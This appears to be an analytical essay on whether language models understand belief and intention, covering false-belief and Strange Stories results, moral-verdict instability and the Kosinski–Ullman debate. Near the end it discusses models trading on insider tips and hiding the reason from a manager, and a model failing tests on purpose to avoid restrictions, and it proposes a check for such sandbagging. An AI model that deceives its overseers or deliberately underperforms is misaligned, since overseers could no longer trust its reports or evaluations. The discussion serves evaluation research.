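Deceiving someone means deliberately causing them to have a false belief. A liar tries to do this by saying something she believes is false, whether or not it actually is. In Wimmer and Perner's story, the character who tried to mislead his rival was lying, even though he was mistaken about the facts and accidentally told the truth. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith isn't lying.

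White lies and double bluffs require a further step of reasoning. A white lie is meant to deceive, but for a kind reason, such as sparing a friend's feelings. In a double bluff, a speaker tells the truth because he expects the listener not to believe it. To recognise one, a reader has to work out what the speaker believes, what he thinks the listener will conclude, and why he wants the listener to conclude it.

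In the Strange Stories, a psychological test, a character says or does something puzzling and the test-taker explains why. In the 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than a group of 50 people, GPT-3.5 scored about the same as them and LLaMA2-70B scored lower. None of the models did better on the published stories than on newly written ones, so they had probably not just memorised the answers. The scores are for the whole test and don't separate lies from jokes or misunderstandings.

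GPT-4 again did better than people on irony, where a speaker means something other than what she says. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones, so it seems to have taken speakers too literally. Without the sincere remarks in the test, this error would have looked the same as a general failure to follow the stories.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* gives scores for each type of Strange Story. All the models scored perfectly on the first two types in the table and on pretence, jokes and misunderstandings.

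| | Lie | White lie | Sarcasm | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude, not thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

All the errors on double bluffs came from one story about hide-and-seek. A clever player who wants to avoid being found immediately can hide behind a tree or in a shed. The shed offers better cover but is the obvious choice, and she picks it. The official answer is that she expects the seeker to rule out the obvious place. The models that lost marks mentioned this explanation but answered that she wanted the better cover. Their answer is reasonable, since picking the shed fits both explanations.

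The errors on sarcasm are more informative. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour bursts and covers everything. His father comes in and says how clean it all is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had looked only at the clean part of the room and had not seen the flour, so they took his remark for sincere praise. Models also misjudged what a person could see in the stories about transparent containers, and here that mistake led them to misread a speaker's intention.

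Models score nearly perfectly on lies, but there is still some doubt about how they do it. In this version of the test, they are asked first whether what the character said was true, and then why the character said it. The first question is a hint that something may be wrong with the statement. The stories about misunderstandings are meant to check that a model doesn't call every false statement a lie, but their plots are different, so a model could use other details to tell them apart from the lies. A better control would keep the same plot and the same sentence and change only what the speaker knew. For example, Tom could tell a friend that the last train has gone when it hasn't, either because he misread the timetable or because he wants her to stay.

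### When new wording changes the verdict

A model that understands why someone acted should reach the same judgment when only the wording of an account changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested this with 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dispute in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault.

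Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that changed when the models read the identical text again. Retelling a dispute from a different point of view altered 24.3%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, and over half of them changed when all kinds of rewriting were counted together. Verdicts against the other party changed only 9% of the time.

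Some of the rewritten versions added evidence. A narrator might admit that he had reacted this way before, or mention that the other person had a history of such behaviour. Such facts could justify a different verdict, and a model that never changed its verdict would be failing to take them into account. These additions altered 10.8% of verdicts, far fewer than changing the point of view did.

In one dispute, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault. The rewritten version replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. This added almost no new information, but three of the models then blamed him. Across the whole set, such self-defence slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator. The models seem to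 have treated confidence as a sign of guilt, although confidence is poor evidence of what someone intended.

The change in point of view can also affect how a reader judges intention. A reader may doubt a narrator who says he was only trying to help, because he is describing his own intentions, but normally accepts the same statement from an outside narrator as part of the story. The rewriting also removed the forum's own vocabulary, and the instructions to the models changed with the format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rightly treat these versions as preserving the conflict, but some of the 24.3% may reflect a sensible reading of who is speaking, and nobody can say how much without human answers.

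Verdicts that change with the instructions are a clearer problem, because the dispute itself stays the same. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original disputes, and moving the instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. Letting the models answer freely changed 55%, but sorting those answers into categories probably added errors, since two people doing the sorting agreed on only 66% of them. Four reasoning models were not much steadier and changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

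### Insider trading under other names

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) examined how models act themselves instead of how they judge others. The study started from a published scenario in which a model that trades shares for a company can illegally use inside information. It varied the names of the company, manager, shares, AI system and software tools, as well as the formatting and wording. The decision and the stakes stayed the same, so the changes should not have affected the answer.

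Changing the company name affected how often four of the seven models made the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 70B made it in none of the runs with some names and in 88.7% with others. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was about 71 percentage points for both DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, and 49 for Qwen3. Overall, changing the wording had a stronger effect than changing a single name.

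Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 trials. They may have a stable disposition not to trade on inside information, or they may have learned in training to recognise this scenario, which has been public for years, and to refuse the trade whatever names are used. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these explanations, because every version kept the scenario's structure.

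For their main study, they therefore wrote three new dilemmas and tested nine mostly newer models on five wordings of each. Eight of the nine changed their behaviour by more than 50 percentage points between wordings in at least one dilemma, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by as much as 99 points. This makes recognition a more plausible explanation for the perfect record on insider trading, but doesn't prove it. Each new dilemma has two defensible options, whereas insider trading is plainly illegal, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models are least stable on unclear cases. The two experiments also used different versions of the models.

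An alteration that changes the right answer would be a better test. Suppose the tip had already appeared in that morning's newspapers, so trading on it was legal. A model that understands why insider trading is wrong should be willing to trade, while one that merely recognises the story would probably still refuse.

Libert and colleagues did something similar with their new dilemmas. In one, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about its data policy, and the assistant can either answer or send a link. In some versions, the legal team has warned that the internal documents contain errors, and the customer prefers to read the policy online. The link is then clearly the better option, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still gave the details itself. Across all versions of this dilemma with a clearly better option, it chose correctly about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose correctly every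 time, although its choices in the unclear versions were unstable.

### Small changes that decide what someone intended

Ullman changed small details in tests of belief so that the right answer changed too. Very little published work does the same for intention. Fränken and colleagues changed the structure of a plan but stated the change in the text. Raimondi and colleagues kept their wording fixed and varied only whether the outcome was good or bad. In Gu and colleagues' stories, the character is always unaware of the problem, so a model never has to identify a similar act as deliberate.

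The stories about Grace could fill some of this gap. Each pair would keep the coffee, the jar and the outcome the same and change only the source of her belief. She might read the label, write it herself or hear from a colleague that it is wrong. A model would answer separate questions about what she thought was in the jar, what she was trying to do and how much blame she deserved.

Separate answers about belief, intention and blame would show where a judgment went wrong. If a model answers that Grace believed her own false label, it has misjudged her belief, and its verdict of attempted murder follows from that. If it answers that she expected sugar but still meant to poison her friend, it has failed to connect her belief to her aim. If it gets both right but blames her heavily for an accident, it may understand her intention and give more weight to the outcome than most adults do.

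## What failures and passes do and do not prove

Kosinski and Ullman disagree mainly about how to tell what a model's answers reflect. A right answer could reflect theory of mind or a shortcut, and a wrong one could reflect a missing ability or something incidental, such as a confusing sentence.

### Kosinski's dilemma

In the first version of his study, Kosinski offered two explanations for the models' scores. Either the models had developed a theory of mind, or they had found patterns in language that lead to the right answers without one. He thought such patterns would be extraordinary, because neither he nor, presumably, the psychologists who designed the tests knew of any. If models could pass that way, it would also be hard to be sure that people don't. Ullman restates this as a dilemma in which we must either accept that the models have a theory of mind or doubt the tests, along with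 much of the research on children.

Psychologists already knew about some of these patterns, though. They had pointed out that a child can pass a false-belief task by assuming that the character must be wrong, and had studied the errors that four- to six-year-olds make about characters who know the truth. So they could doubt the tests a little without giving up on them. Kosinski cites this work in the later version of his study, where he added true-belief controls. By then he had also softened his position. He thought that recall and language patterns probably explained some of the models' correct answers, and asked readers to consider that tracking mental states explained others.

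Ullman first argued that the models had not really passed, since they failed his altered tests. But he expected later models to pass these too, so he also argued that a test can be valid for children but not for machines. Similarly, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording of the same words set off by a detector, because something different produced them.

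Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, give another example, the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead. A child who looks in a mirror and touches her own forehead presumably recognises herself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but its success would be no reason to doubt what the test reveals about children.

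### Passing by looking up the answer

Ullman's argument draws on the philosopher Ned Block, whose 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the programmers' machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would answer as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

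No altered story could reveal that Block's machine lacks intelligence, because its programmers would also have written answers to questions about clear bags. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many sensible strings of words to store. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, and even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10³⁶ would remain. Block's argument shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it leaves open whether a real language model works like his machine. Experiments by Prakash and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 70B, at least, does not. On simple stories, it matched each drink with a character and a container, a procedure that also works for stories nobody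 has written before.

Block also warns against the opposite mistake. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out some inner processes, such as looking up stored conversations, but doesn't require every intelligent being to think like a person. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it works differently from people.

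A better reason to treat children and models differently is that they have had different chances to learn the test. Ullman notes that children get far less input than language models. A four-year-old has probably never heard of Sally and Anne, so she is unlikely to pass by remembering how such stories end, whereas a model may have read hundreds of versions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to other concepts. It reports that models can correctly answer "keystone" questions, which people could hardly get right without understanding the concept, and still not understand it.

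The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, and concluded that a computer doing the same understands nothing. Kosinski imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room of this kind. He argues that the whole brain would still understand Chinese, although no single room would. By his reasoning, if we built this brain one room at a time, theory of mind would have to appear at some point.

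This is an argument that a machine *could* have a theory of mind, a possibility Ullman accepts. It doesn't establish that a network that can pass false-belief tests has one, and Kosinski leaves that question to the reader.

### How much one failure should count

Ullman thinks a single clear failure can outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 problems such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would score above 99%, but he would conclude that it has memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

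Most people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, because they would lose track of a digit. The failure is evidence about the machine's method only if the problem requires little besides that method. The kind of error also matters. An answer of 55,493, which is off by one digit, looks like a slip in a real calculation, while 21 looks like something copied from 3 × 7. On the altered stories, the models usually gave the answer that would have been right before the alteration, which is more like answering 21.

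Kosinski compares the failures in Ullman's examples to white swans, and tasks that the model can solve to black swans. Seeing a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones or show how common they are. But the dispute is about whether the model has a general ability, since nobody denies that it solves some tasks. One clear counterexample can be strong evidence against a general ability. Kosinski's claim that no experiment can prove that a model lacks a theory of mind is more defensible.

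How much a result should count depends on how likely it would be under each explanation:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | shortcut) / P(result | reasoning)

The table compares a model that uses a shortcut with one that reasons about beliefs. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the method.

| Result | Shortcut user | Real reasoner | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
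| Passes a familiar story | 95% | 98% | reasoning, 1.03 to 1 |
| Fails an alteration that people find easy | 80% | 5% | a shortcut, 16 to 1 |
| Passes an alteration that people find easy | 20% | 95% | reasoning, 4.75 to 1 |
| Fails an alteration that people often fail | 80% | 50% | a shortcut, 1.6 to 1 |
| Passes an alteration that people often fail | 20% | 50% | reasoning, 2.5 to 1 |

With these numbers, Ullman is right about the easy alterations. Twenty passes on familiar stories favour reasoning by only about 1.9 to 1, assuming the results are independent. One failure on an easy alteration shifts the odds to about 8.6 to 1 in favour of a shortcut. But if people fail the alteration half the time, the same 20 passes and one failure slightly favour reasoning.

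The lower ratio of 1.6 to 1 applies only to alterations that people also fail, such as the transfer stories with transparent containers or with the object *on* the containers. A failure on the phone call, which people passed, is much stronger evidence of a shortcut. Ullman's four popcorn stories have no human scores, so nobody knows which ratio applies to them.

Further failures don't necessarily multiply the odds by 16 each time. If a model misreads the sentence about what John doesn't know, it may fail every story that contains that sentence, and those failures together provide little more evidence than one.

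A model may also reason about some stories and use a shortcut for others. If it did each for half the stories, it would fail 42.5% of the easy alterations. In a set of 40, we would expect it to fail about 17, compared with 32 for a model that always used the shortcut and two for one that always reasoned. To identify such a mixed model, researchers need to know how often it fails, as Kosinski says.

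### Whether a sceptic could ever lose

Ullman also thinks researchers should start by strongly presuming that a model has no theory of mind. People readily see minds where there are none, and they can easily make the same mistake with a model that writes fluently.

Repeated passes can offset strong initial scepticism. Suppose a sceptic begins with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a shortcut. With the numbers above, two independent passes on easy alterations would change those odds to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of reasoning. If the sceptic began at 99 to 1 for a shortcut, three such passes would make the odds roughly even.

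These passes are strong evidence only because a shortcut user would rarely manage them. That is why Ullman would not publish a systematic set of altered stories, which developers could train on. If training raised a shortcut user's chance of passing an alteration from 20% to 90%, a pass would favour reasoning by less than 1.1 to 1. He admits in a footnote that his own paper probably contributes to this problem, and apologises. He compares testing models to the punishment of the Danaids, who in Greek myth must fill a basin full of holes, because by the time someone has shown that one system lacks an ability, people are claiming that the next one has it.

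As an extreme case, Hu and colleagues describe a program that "learns" multiplication by adding each problem it gets wrong to a table, with its answer. It makes fewer mistakes over time but never learns to multiply. They worry that companies may do something similar when they update a commercial model with the questions testers have sent it. They recommend testing models whose parameters are public, since those stay the same between tests.

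Ullman's view would be untestable if he counted every failure against the models and attributed every pass to training. New stories could help show whether a model passes because it learned from published alterations or because it learned to reason about beliefs. In the first case, it should improve on stories that resemble those alterations but do little better on others, such as one in which a character learns what is in a bag from its rattle. In the second, it should improve on both kinds. Researchers could write such stories after a model's release, collect human answers and keep the stories private until they had tested the model. They could also agree with sceptics beforehand on what score would change the sceptics' minds.

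### When the ability is there but unreliable

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired person may botch a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. When de Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models steadier without giving them a new ability, they credit the older models with competence and attribute their errors to performance.

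The proposed check of giving a base model many attempts at each story would not work for stories with two possible answers, because a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The researchers would need to grade the reasoning as well, or use stories in which the object could be in many places.

A defender of the models can also make this view untestable by excusing every failure as a lapse in performance. The excuse is credible only if the defender can identify what interfered and show that removing it helps without giving away the answer. Strachan and colleagues came close to this with the faux pas stories when they asked GPT-4 what was more likely instead of what was certain. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* recommends examining the model's internal workings as the most direct way to find out whether such a factor caused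 a failure.

Researchers should also make the same allowances for models as for people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing animals or machines with an exaggerated idea of human ability. Researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as carelessness. Ullman showed a mild form of this bias when he first assumed that people would pass all his altered tests. If people failed the "on" story because its question was ambiguous, a model may fail it for the same reason.

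The distinction between competence and performance doesn't matter for some purposes. Hu and colleagues think a scientific test should isolate the ability in question, but they accept a much stricter standard for a product that could cause emotional or physical harm. If a crisis-line chatbot misreads a caller's intention because of an awkward sentence, it hardly matters to the caller that the chatbot would have understood a clearer one.

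### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues think the dispute persists partly because people mean different things when they say that a model has a theory of mind. They may mean that it infers the same mental states as people do from the same actions, or that it also does so by the same computation. The strongest version adds that this computation works backwards from actions to mental states, using a theory of how minds produce actions. In their view, most of the positive evidence concerns behaviour and most of the negative evidence concerns computation, so both sides could be right.

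This doesn't fully reconcile Kosinski and Ullman. A model that answers "chocolate" for the clear bag has failed to match the behaviour Ullman expects of people, regardless of what it computed internally. Altered stories still test behaviour, but with less familiar material.

Hu and colleagues would rather test for the computation. One benchmark they recommend, AGENT, trains a model on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then tests the model on a character who goes through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. Both characters save effort, but a model that had only learned about bridges should fail the test.

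Requiring a model to use the same computation as people would be too strict. Psychologists don't agree on what that computation is, and Block's Martians, who are intelligent but process information differently from us, would fail the requirement. A more reasonable standard is that a model's method should work in unfamiliar situations and give consistent answers. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for consistency without assuming that it thinks like a person, and its answers were still inconsistent.

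### What errors about intention would reveal

Suppose Tom padlocks a windowless garden shed and goes home, not knowing that his brother is inside. He has trapped his brother by accident. Suppose instead that he padlocks a greenhouse while his brother stands in plain view behind the glass. Tom has probably locked him in on purpose. A model that still calls it an accident has made a mistake, and further versions of the story could help show why.

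A model that fails may be missing a fact about the physical world. If it doesn't take into account that greenhouse walls are transparent, it should also fail questions that don't involve anyone's mind, such as whether a camera outside would capture a chair inside. Its answer about Tom should improve once the story says that people can see through the walls. If the model is right about the camera but wrong about Tom until the story says that he sees his brother, it can use the physical fact but fails to apply it to a person. That is much closer to a failure of theory of mind, and GPT-4's results on the edited stories by Pi and colleagues look more like this.

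A model without a concept of intention would misjudge even stories that state what a character knows and wants. For example, a story could say that Tom sees his brother, wants to keep him there and locks the door for that reason. If the model still called this an accident, or called the shed case deliberate because the brother suffered just as much, its judgment would not depend on what Tom knew and wanted.

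Such a model might also understand knowledge but treat everything a person foresees as something she intends. It would then not distinguish a torturer from a dentist who knows that an injection will hurt.

An unreliable model's errors would be more scattered. It would judge Tom correctly with some names and phrasings and incorrectly with others, and might change its answer when given the same story again. A reminder to consider what Tom could see should help whether the story involves a greenhouse, an open door or a clear bag. The moral verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected shifted in this way when someone else narrated the dispute, although those disputes have no agreed right answers.

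People would need to judge Tom's case first. Some might excuse him for not looking through the glass, and a model that agreed with them would not be making an error.

### Understanding intention and caring about it

A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still deceive people. The character in Wimmer and Perner's story could mislead his rival only by working out what the rival would believe. Kosinski notes that machines able to track people's states of mind would be better at giving advice and calming conflicts, but also at deceit, manipulation and psychological abuse.

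A model understands someone's intention if it can infer what they are trying to do. It also cares about that intention if this knowledge affects its own conduct in the right way, for instance by making it unwilling to exploit someone's honest mistake. GPT-5's success at giving characters false beliefs is evidence of understanding. But the researchers had set those goals, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model would deceive anyone of its own accord.

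Evidence about whether a model cares about honesty has to come from situations in which deception would help it achieve a goal. Even then, the same act can have different causes. A model might trade on a confidential tip because it doesn't realise the tip is confidential, in which case it has misunderstood what its source knew or meant. If it does realise this, but makes the trade and hides the reason from its manager, it has understood the situation well enough to conceal it. Training this second model on more stories about belief would not make it honest, and might make it better at deceiving people.

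A model's aims could also affect its test scores. Block notes that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently if it believed that doing so was against its interest. A model with a reason to seem less capable could fail a false-belief story on purpose. Nothing suggests that davinci-003 did this with Ullman's stories. To check for this in more capable models, testers could tell the model in some runs that a high score will lead to restrictions on it and in others that a low score will, then compare the scores.
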